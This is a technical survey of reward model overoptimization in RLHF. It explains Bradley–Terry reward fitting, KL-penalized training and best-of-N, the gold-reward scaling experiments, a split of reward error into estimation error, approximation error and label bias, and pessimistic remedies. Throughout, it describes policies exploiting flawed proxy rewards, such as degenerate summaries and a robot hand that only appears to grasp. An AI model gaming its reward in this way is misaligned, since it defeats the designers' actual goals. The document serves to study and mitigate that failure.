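# Estimation error and systematic misspecification as sources of reward model overoptimization

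## How a learned reward model gets overoptimized

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgments of their answers. Raters compare answers two at a time, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the raters will choose. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model replaces the raters at this stage because paying people to judge every answer the language model generates would cost far too much.

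The true reward, written r*, is how good a response is by the standard the designers care about. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, which stands in for the true reward and can be wrong. Training raises the proxy reward, and for a while the true reward usually rises with it. Overoptimization is the regime that may come later, in which raising the proxy reward further leaves the true reward flat or lowers it. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

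### From comparisons to a score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the method to train models that summarize Reddit posts. They showed hired labelers a post with two summaries, asked which was better, and released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons.

A choice between two summaries comes without a number attached, so developers need an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and treats each choice as a noisy reading of a difference in reward. For a prompt x and two responses A and B,

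P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)])).

When two responses have equal rewards, raters are equally likely to choose either. If response A's reward is higher by 1, raters choose it 73% of the time; this rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. Because these predictions depend only on the difference, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change them. Researchers therefore fix the zero point by convention, often at the average score of the model they start from.

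Developers fit the reward function by maximum likelihood: they look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice this means minimizing

loss = −average of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and the average runs over all comparisons. Each comparison pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down, and the push weakens as the model becomes surer of the right answer. If raters chose A over B in 88 of 100 comparisons, the best fit would put A about 2 points above B. Real datasets rarely contain anything like 100 verdicts on one pair, though. The reward model is itself a language model, with an added output that gives a single number, and it has to generalize from the responses that raters compared to the vastly larger number that nobody did.

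### Two ways of optimizing the score

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the model that produces responses is the policy, and the model as it was before reward optimization is the reference policy. Developers could simply train the policy to maximize the proxy reward. Usually they subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy:

adjusted reward = r(x, y) − τ log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

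Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy being trained gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference policy, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. A response that is ten times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy incurs a penalty of 2.3τ. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when the two are identical. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then changes the policy in small steps to increase the adjusted reward.

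The other common method, best-of-N, leaves the policy's weights alone. The developer samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This too shifts the distribution of responses, and if ties are negligible, the KL divergence from the reference policy is log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 0.6 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) for N = 4, 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Once N is large, doubling the number of samples adds only about 0.7 nats, so moving far from the reference policy takes a great many samples. Even so, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that with WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions, best-of-64 outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps in part because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts.

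### The gold-reward experiment

Stiennon and colleagues had already observed overoptimization using human judges. They trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences. For a post by a 28-year-old in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, the overoptimized summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ended with a plea for help. Summaries of quite different posts, about a broken fridge or a roommate's rent, had nearly the same wording.

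Measuring such a decline precisely takes a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human labelers. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its score as the true reward, called the gold reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO (with no KL penalty in the main runs), and scored the responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

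The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward rose, flattened and fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and found that two simple formulas fit the curves:

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold reward gained over the initial policy. Roughly, α measures how effectively optimization raises the gold reward and β how fast the returns diminish; both depend on the method and on the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond these zero points, the policy would score lower on the gold reward than the initial policy. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to d = 0, where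 its slope is infinite, but Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fit or extrapolated worse. The best-of-N formula was tested more strictly: they chose it using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and scores on single prompts change less regularly. Best-of-10 with a small proxy selected "A sponge" as the answer to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-100 selected an answer about tornadoes, which the proxy scored far higher than the sponge and the gold model scored far lower. Best-of-30,000 selected a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

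Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to reach its peak gold reward and to fall from it, so d is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. They look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold reward at any given distance from the initial policy. The penalty acted like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

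With the number of comparisons held at 90,000, larger proxies did better, and β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning α hardly changed, so a larger proxy helped almost entirely by making the gold reward peak later and decline more gently. Policy size mattered less. A policy of 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization than one of 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

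More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Above that threshold, every proxy improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Making four passes over 2,000 comparisons instead of one did not change the gold score, but making one pass over 8,000 improved it substantially. α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data than with model size, and Gao and colleagues gave no formula relating them to the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

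Gao and colleagues conclude that independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy reward cannot by itself explain why the gold reward eventually falls. If the proxy reward were the gold reward plus such noise, picking responses with high proxy scores would partly mean picking those with high noise. With the gold reward and the noise both centered at zero, the expected gold reward of a response would be its proxy reward times Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)). Expected gold reward would then rise more slowly than proxy reward, but it would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the measured decline to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better among the responses the gold model labeled, the proxy may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

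An imperfect proxy need not produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every response correctly, so best-of-N with it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the responses that optimization selects. In practice they often do, and dropping the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, using GPT-4 to judge quality. They found that the formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fit the results of these methods.

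### The limits of gold labels

In the gold-reward design the labels are correct by construction. The gold model defines what is good and also does the labeling, so a proxy that learned to predict the labels perfectly would rank responses perfectly. Whatever goes wrong must come from having too few comparisons, from having them on the wrong responses, or from a proxy too small to imitate its teacher. (The last is a real possibility when a model of 3 million parameters has to imitate one of 6 billion.)

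Human labels differ from gold labels in at least two ways, and the first is that they are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) rebuilt the experiment with openly available models and added a condition with 25% of the labels wrong, because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time. Random mistakes like these slow learning but don't change which response the labels favor overall, since the better response still wins three comparisons out of four.

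Human labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction, and no version of the gold design described so far includes such errors. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work. They write that overoptimization can come from the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, as well as from the mismatch between the reward model and the labels. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Stiennon and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, an earlier summarization project whose labelers rated its summaries highly although its researchers thought them fairly poor. To avoid a repeat, Stiennon and colleagues used measures that improve labels without adding more of them: they wrote detailed instructions, answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room and kept checking the labelers' choices against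 their own.

In the 2023 conference version of their paper, Gao and colleagues add that a synthetic setup can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. They also point out that reward models may be substantially correlated. If a proxy and its gold model share a mistake, the experiment counts the mistake as a success.

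So the finding that more comparisons help applies to a setting where additional comparisons always give more accurate information about the true reward. Outside that setting, opinions differ on what kind of problem overoptimization is. Gao and colleagues remark that overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of a finite sample, can count as a special case of Goodhart's law. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, separates the two and teaches overoptimization as a measurement problem, in which the policy really does get better at the wrong thing. An old example supports Lambert's view. Stiennon and colleagues also optimized summaries for ROUGE, a fixed formula that scores a summary by its overlap with a reference text, and quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models. ROUGE has no parameters to fit, so more comparisons could not have improved it.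 They can at least partly fix a learned reward model, as the gold-reward experiment shows. When optimizing against a reward model trained on human choices makes a policy worse, how much of the harm would more comparisons remove?

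## Which reward errors shrink with more preference data

More comparisons from the same raters bring a reward model closer to some limit. If that limit is the true reward, enough data would eventually remove the error, but otherwise developers will keep optimizing the wrong reward, however precisely they estimate it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, puts the whole gap between true and proxy reward into a single error term and discusses the resulting harm as both model misspecification and amplified estimation error. That term needs to be split because more labels reduce only the estimation error.

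### Three parts of the error

Two intermediate rewards do the splitting. Let r_label be the reward implied by the raters' choice probabilities: if raters would, in the long run, choose one response over another 73% of the time, r_label puts it 1 point higher. Let r_fit be the best reward in the model class given unlimited comparisons from the same collection process, meaning the same kinds of raters, instructions, prompts and responses. Then

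proxy − r* = (proxy − r_fit) + (r_fit − r_label) + (r_label − r*).

The bracketed terms are, in order, estimation error, approximation error and label bias. More comparisons shrink estimation error but don't change the other two, which together make up misspecification. The subtraction is meaningful only if all four rewards have the same zero point.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that r_fit, the Bradley–Terry fit with unlimited data, minimizes the average KL divergence between the raters' choice probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If some reward in the class reproduces the choice probabilities exactly, r_fit recovers them for every pair that raters compare, and approximation error is zero on those pairs. Otherwise, r_fit is a compromise that is closest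 on the pairs raters see most. Even unlimited data can leave r_fit undetermined for responses that no comparison covers.

Sometimes no reward function of any size can match the raters' choices. The Bradley–Terry model requires reward differences to add up, so if raters choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they must choose A over C 88% of the time. Raters who chose A over C only 73% of the time, or who had circular preferences, would violate this requirement. In that case r_label doesn't exist as a single function, and the error has to be split using choice probabilities rather than rewards. The mismatch still counts as approximation error.

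Approximation error can leave the wrong response ranked highest even when every label is sound. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses, X, Y and Z, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy itself on the comparisons. Each policy implies a reward function, so a policy with few parameters can express only a limited set of reward functions. The policy in the example has one parameter and, near its starting point, can express only rewards of the form (t, −t, 0). Raters choose exactly as the true rewards predict, and the data are unlimited.

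If nearly all the comparisons are between X and Z, the best fit has t close to 1, which ranks Y, the best response, last. With equal numbers of comparisons for the three pairs, t is about −0.43 and Y ranks first. t becomes positive once X–Z comparisons outnumber those for each other pair by about 3.6 to 1. Collecting more data in the same lopsided proportions would not correct the ranking, but changing the mix of pairs would.

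A richer model class reduces approximation error but can increase estimation error. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares a reward model with a general preference model, which estimates the choice probability for each pair separately and so can represent circular preferences. If raters label every pair of K responses equally often and a reward function does describe their preferences, the upper bound on the worst error is larger for the general model by a factor of order √K, because the reward model pools the K − 1 comparisons involving each response. With 100 responses, the factor is roughly ten. A developer with little data might sensibly accept some approximation error in exchange for lower estimation error.

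Learning theorists have long separated these two errors. *Sample Complexity of Preference-Based Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Networks* (2023) bounds the error of a learned reward by the approximation error of the network class together with the class's complexity. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) adds a term to the usual finite-sample error for learners' mistaken beliefs about an environment they cannot fully observe. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, also lists optimization as a separate problem, because training may fail to find the best fit. Any such failure is included in proxy − r_fit, and more comparisons may not fix it. The examples below assume that training succeeds.

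The phrase "from the same collection process" also matters, because targeted data can move r_fit itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports an experiment that retrained a reward model on comparisons aimed at behaviors an earlier policy had exploited. Average accuracy on the test set stayed about the same. During optimization against the new model, scores on a separate evaluation again rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing, and the policy mostly used different exploits. The experiment can't show whether the new exploits came from too little data or from a limit that was still wrong.

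### Random mistakes and shared ones

More data can make up for random mistakes in the labels. Suppose each label has a probability ε of being reversed, regardless of the responses. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that a developer who knows ε can correct the training loss so that the effects of the reversals cancel on average. The reversals multiply their bound on the resulting policy's shortfall by 1/(1 − 2ε), but the bound still shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of comparisons. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the factor is 2, so it takes four times as many comparisons to reach the same bound as with clean labels. If 40% are wrong, it takes 25 times as many.

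Without the correction, some systematic error remains. If a quarter of labels are reversed, a choice probability of 88% becomes 69%, so a reward difference of 2 shrinks to 0.80, while a difference of 1 shrinks to 0.47. The differences are also no longer quite additive, since two differences of 1 now sum to 0.94 rather than 0.80. This shrinkage is mostly harmless for best-of-N, which uses only the ranking. In training with a KL penalty, it has much the same effect as a stronger penalty.

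Aouad and colleagues tested milder noise that the Bradley–Terry model already allows for. They sampled labels from their gold model's choice probabilities, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The best gold reward reachable by optimization still grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as with clean labels, though the curve fit slightly less well. They suspect that averaging out the noise takes more samples.

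More preference data does not shrink errors that consistently favor the same kind of answer. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that raters under strain might come to favor emotionally validating answers. They illustrate the effect with hypothetical numbers and have not measured it. If raters make 20% of their judgments under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the validating answer by 0.15, the overall probability rises by 0.03. For two equally good answers, it goes from 0.50 to 0.53, and the fitted reward gap goes from 0 to 0.12, regardless of the number of labels.

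The 0.12 gap from the shared bias is negligible in a small dataset. The standard error of a reward difference estimated from n comparisons of one evenly matched pair is 2/√n, which falls below 0.12 after about 280 comparisons. Beyond that point, the bias is larger than the typical random error. Optimization then magnifies the bias. Under a KL penalty of strength τ, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the favored answer by exp(0.12/τ), or about 3.3 when τ = 0.1.

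Some mistakes are shared within groups of raters, which puts them between independent mistakes and a bias common to everyone. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200 who work under the same conditions. If judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Hiring more people into the same five groups could never raise that figure above 50. Adding new groups would help, because each would err in its own direction. Whether a group's shared error counts as estimation error or label bias therefore depends on whether "more data" includes data from new groups. For a developer who will only ever use the same five groups, it is a bias.

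Labels can be biased even when nobody makes a mistake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot that learns from its users, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of value from the information, while the other 20% gain 10, the information is worth 1.2 units on average. But users prefer an answer without it in four comparisons out of five, so the labels imply that including it lowers the reward by 1.4 points. Every user has reported their preference honestly, but the reward is wrong if the designers care about average benefit.

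More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single reward function fitted to unlimited data pooled from such raters ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to another response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines the count relative to the responses the developer chooses to compare, so that choice can also affect the ranking.

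### Three responses to one prompt

In this example, estimation error and label bias favor different responses. Response A is short and correct. Response B is long and padded, and raters overrate it. Response C is a kind of answer that raters have hardly seen. The model class can assign any reward to each response, so there is no approximation error.

| Response | True reward | Label-implied reward | Estimate | Standard error | Estimate minus two standard errors |
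|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short and correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| B: long and padded | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.02 | 1.26 |
| C: rare | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1 | −0.2 |

Such numbers could arise if raters compare each response with a standard answer whose reward is 0. A standard error of 0.02 requires more than 12,000 comparisons. C has won six of its seven comparisons, which gives an estimated reward of log 6, or about 1.8, with a standard error of about 1. A response exactly as good as the standard answer would win at least six of seven comparisons about 6% of the time. Among fifty such rare responses, about three would do this well by luck, and a search for high scores would find them.

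A developer who picks the highest estimate gets C, which has 1.0 less true reward than A. All of C's excess score is estimation error, so a few hundred more comparisons would bring its estimate down close to 0.

The developer could instead choose pessimistically, by a lower confidence bound. Liu and colleagues give the general form, which subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty score from each reward. Subtracting two standard errors puts C at −0.2, far below the others, so the developer chooses B. The loss shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4.

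More data doesn't remove the remaining 0.4. With unlimited comparisons, the estimates become 1.0, 1.3 and 0, the lower bounds equal the estimates, and plain maximization also chooses B. A more cautious bound wouldn't help either, because A and B have the same standard error, and subtracting any multiple of it leaves B 0.3 ahead. Regret bounds, which limit how much reward a pessimistic rule can lose, usually assume that the labels follow the true reward, an assumption that is false here.

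Raters choose B over A 57% of the time, but they would choose A 60% of the time if they judged by the true rewards. Both figures look like ordinary disagreement between two decent answers, so the raters' choices give little sign of the error.

### Picking the best of 100

With many responses, estimation error and label bias act together, and a model with normal distributions shows how much each one costs. Let every response have a quality and a length, both standard normal and independent of each other. For now the true reward is quality alone. Raters also like length, so that

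proxy = quality + 0.5 × length + noise.

The noise represents estimation error. Its variance is 1,000/n, where n is the number of comparisons, so the proxy's variance is V = 1 + 0.25 + 1,000/n. For simplicity, the noise is the same size for common and rare responses, although real estimation error differs between them.

The largest of 100 standard normal draws is 2.51 on average, so the winner of best-of-100 has a proxy reward of about 2.51 × √V. Of each point of proxy, quality accounts on average for 1/V. The winner's expected quality is therefore 2.51/√V:

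- 1,000 comparisons: 1.67
- 10,000 comparisons: 2.16
- unlimited comparisons: 2.24
- no error of either kind: 2.51

At 1,000 comparisons, the shortfall from error-free selection is 0.84, and unlimited data would eliminate about two-thirds of it. Ten times as many comparisons reduce the shortfall by 0.49, to 0.35. Unlimited further data would reduce it by only another 0.08, and the raters' preference for length accounts for three-quarters of the remaining 0.35. A developer who extrapolated from the first tenfold increase would badly overestimate the benefit of the next.

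Training with a KL penalty gives the same proportions as best-of-100. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyzes a reward that mixes true quality with a spurious feature, much like the one here. The ideal penalized policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(proxy/τ) and rescales. With normal distributions, this raises average quality by 1/τ at a KL divergence of V/(2τ²), so the gain at a divergence of K is √(2K/V). For any K, that is 67% of the error-free gain at 1,000 comparisons, 86% at 10,000 and 89% with unlimited comparisons.

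Normal draws describe some real experiments fairly well. Aouad and colleagues model optimization as a choice among such draws, and this model predicts the square-root-logarithmic growth they observed. However, their labels came from the gold model, so their data contain no systematic bias like the one toward length.

### When selection lowers the true reward

So far length has been a harmless distraction that uses up some of the selection pressure. Now let it do damage, with true reward = quality − c × length. As data accumulate, the winner of best-of-100 gets longer as well as better: its average length rises from 0.84 at 1,000 comparisons to 1.12 in the limit, because there is less noise to blunt the raters' preference. Its expected true reward is

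2.51 × (1 − 0.5c)/√V.

An average response scores 0, so selection helps when c is below 2 and hurts when c is above 2. In general, if raters give length a weight of b, selection lowers the true reward once b × c exceeds 1. The number of comparisons affects only the size of the gain or loss, and when selection hurts, more data increase the loss. With c = 3, the expected true reward is −0.84 at 1,000 comparisons, −1.08 at 10,000 and −1.12 with unlimited data.

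This version still can't produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, since a given c makes optimization either good or bad at every strength. A curved relation between length and value is enough to produce it. Suppose true reward = quality − length², so that answers lose value by being much too short or much too long. Mild selection then mostly raises quality, while strong selection adds a little more quality and a lot of excess length. The gain is roughly a multiple of d minus a multiple of d², where d is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N.

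With unlimited comparisons, the gain over an average response in this last case peaks at about 1.2 near N = 50 and drops to about 0.7 by N = 10,000. With only 1,000 comparisons, the gain peaks slightly lower, at 1.1, when N is in the hundreds. It is still about 1.0 at N = 10,000, so the noisier reward model gives better results with that much sampling.

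## The case that overoptimization comes mainly from too little data

Much of the statistical theory of RLHF assumes that raters' choices follow the true reward, and attributes overoptimization to estimation error alone. On this view, response C in the three-response example is typical, because most of a language model's possible responses have few or no relevant comparisons. Some of their scores are therefore far too high by chance, and stronger optimization finds more of these overrated responses.

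Several facts fit this account. The gold-reward experiment produced overoptimization even though its labels contained no mistakes, and overoptimization shrank as Gao and colleagues added comparisons. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) point out that online methods, which keep collecting feedback while the policy trains, reduce overoptimization. This would be expected if the cause is too little data on the responses the policy has moved toward. Huang and colleagues also distinguish overoptimization from ordinary overfitting. A reward model can predict held-out comparisons well and still be badly wrong about the responses a new policy prefers, because the held-out comparisons come from the old policy.

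The account also suggests a remedy that needs no new labels: the pessimistic choice that ruled out response C.

### A confidence bound on a linear reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turned this argument into theorems. They describe each prompt and response by a list of d numbers, the features φ(x, y), and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them:

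r*(x, y) = θ* · φ(x, y).

The features are known and fixed, so only the d weights in θ* have to be estimated from the comparisons. For a language model, the features could be the output of a pretrained network with its last layer removed. Raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with this reward.

The next step is to work out how far the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ can be from θ*. A comparison between A and B carries information only about the direction φ(A) − φ(B), in which the two responses differ. Let Σ be the d × d matrix that records, averaged over all n comparisons, how much the compared responses differed in each direction. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

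√[(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*)] ≤ C √[(d + log(1/δ))/n],

leaving out a small correction for directions that no comparison tested. This inequality confines θ* to an ellipsoid centered on θ̂. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that many comparisons tested and long in directions that few did. The factor C grows exponentially with the size of the largest possible rewards: when one response is far better than another, raters nearly always choose it, and their choices reveal little about how large the gap is.

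The pessimistic rule then gives each policy the lowest average reward that any θ in the ellipsoid would assign it, and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. If φ̄ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, measured from some fixed baseline, this lowest value is

θ̂ · φ̄ − (radius of the ellipsoid) × √(φ̄ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ̄).

The rule of subtracting two standard errors is a simple case. The square root measures coverage, and it is smaller the more often the comparisons tested the features that the policy's responses have.

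The guarantee follows in three steps. Suppose that θ* does lie in the ellipsoid. Then no policy's lower bound exceeds its true reward, and

true reward of the chosen policy
≥ lower bound of the chosen policy
≥ lower bound of the best policy
≥ true reward of the best policy − 2 × penalty on the best policy.

The regret, meaning the shortfall from the best policy, is therefore at most twice the best policy's penalty. If the data cover the best policy well, this bound is of order √[(d + log(1/δ))/n]. With 4,000 features, 100,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the expression is 0.20 before multiplying by C and the coverage term. Four times as many comparisons would halve it. Zhu and colleagues also show that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

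Errors in the scores of all the other responses no longer appear in the bound, so the comparisons only need to cover the responses a good policy gives, not every response a policy might try. If they don't cover the best policy, the same argument applies to any other policy, so the pessimistic choice is nearly as good as any policy the data cover.

### Four responses that defeat maximum likelihood

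Simply maximizing the estimated reward has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example that has four responses and true weights θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The last column of the table below gives the estimates that can result from one unlucky comparison in a large dataset.

| Response | Features | True reward | Unlucky estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.4 |
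| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature, so they give information only about the second weight. The first weight has to be estimated from the one remaining comparison, between responses 2 and 3. Response 3 is better by a full point, but raters still choose response 2 with probability 27%. When they do, a larger first weight always fits that choice better, so maximum likelihood makes that weight as large as the limit on the weights allows. With the limit that Zhu and colleagues set, the estimate is near 1.4, although the true value is −1.

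The developer then picks response 1 and loses 1.0 compared with response 4. Since this happens in more than a quarter of datasets, the expected regret for large n is about 0.27, well above the 0.1 that the theorem states for every n above 1. (The published proof treats n above 500. The result also holds for smaller n, because the first weight could come out negative after the unlucky choice only if response 1 won more than four-fifths of its comparisons with response 2, and its chance of winning each one is 52%.)

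A pessimistic developer, who subtracts two standard errors from each estimated reward, would avoid this mistake. A single comparison leaves a standard error of at least 2 on the first weight, so the subtraction puts responses 1 and 2 below −2. Response 4 depends only on the second weight, whose standard error is about 2/√n. With little data the developer would choose response 3, giving up 0.1 in reward, and would typically switch to response 4 after about 1,600 comparisons.

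The regret persists for every n because only one comparison gives information about the first weight, however large the dataset. If one in a thousand comparisons did so instead, a million comparisons would include a thousand of them, and maximum likelihood would almost certainly pick response 4. The error is thus estimation error in the sense used here. It is a realistic worry for language models, where some responses will always have had only one relevant comparison.

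Zhu and colleagues regard the decline that Gao and colleagues measured as an instance of the same failure, but the two match only partially. The failure in the example requires a rater to choose the worse response by chance, which never happens when a gold model always labels the higher-scoring response as better. In both cases, though, poor coverage forces the reward model to extrapolate.

### Pessimism for language models

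A linear reward with fixed features describes only the last layer of a real reward model. When Zhu and colleagues allow nonlinear rewards, their bound gains a term that doesn't shrink as n grows, and they leave removing it as an open problem. No one can directly compute such a confidence ellipsoid for a network with billions of weights, so later researchers look for training objectives that are pessimistic without it.

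Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the ellipsoid with an adversary. For each policy, the adversary chooses a reward function that gives the policy a low score, but is penalized for fitting the comparisons poorly. The developer wants the policy that does best against this adversary. Under certain conditions, the problem reduces to minimizing the DPO loss plus an imitation loss, which is lower when the policy gives higher probability to the responses that raters chose.

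Their illustration has three responses, a, b and c, with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which a beat b. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of b's probability to a's, so it reaches its minimum when b's probability is zero, even if the policy gives half of the probability to c, the worst response. The imitation term moves that probability to a. In tests with two models of about 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the new method's answers to DPO's 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other. Each figure comes from 150 prompts and has a standard error of about 4 points, so these tests are weak evidence by themselves.

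Huang and colleagues object that the reduction to this simple loss needs a convexity condition that language models don't meet, and they construct a case in which the method fails without it. They attribute the failure to the KL penalty, which grows too slowly as responses get rarer. If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 samples, its KL divergence from the reference policy is 9.2 nats. For a response that appears once in a million samples, the divergence is 13.8 nats, only 1.5 times as much. But comparisons sampled from the reference policy would include the rarer response a hundred times less often, which makes the standard error of its estimated reward ten times as large.

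The chi-squared divergence grows with this uncertainty. Up to constants, it is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses, which is 10,000 in the first case and 1,000,000 in the second, so its square root grows tenfold, as the standard error does. In chi-squared preference optimization, Huang and colleagues add this divergence to DPO by changing one line, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the penalty has strength 0.1, the best KL-penalized policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(10), or 22,000, while the chi-squared version can multiply it by up to roughly 11. For a suitable penalty strength, the method's regret against any given policy is of order √(coverage/n), times terms for the size of the policy class and the range of rewards. Coverage here is the average of π/π_ref for the policy being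 compared against.

Both methods require the developer to know the distribution that generated the compared responses, or at least a policy close to it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often don't know this, since popular datasets include responses from proprietary models whose probabilities are not public. Its method trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favors responses that all of them give a reasonable probability. The proof covers only a finite table of prompts and responses with no generalization between entries. In experiments with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while the new method's win rate, with a large enough ensemble,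 rose and then leveled off.

The guarantees of Zhu and colleagues, Liu, Lu and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues share four assumptions:

- **Realizability.** The model class contains the true reward. For Zhu and colleagues this means that the reward is linear in known features. Huang and colleagues assume that the policy class contains the ideal penalized policy, which in their setting amounts to the same thing.
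- **Labels that follow the true reward.** Raters choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities computed from r* itself.
- **Bounded rewards.** The constants in all three bounds grow exponentially with the bound.
- **Coverage.** The comparisons represent the responses of whichever good policy the method is supposed to match.

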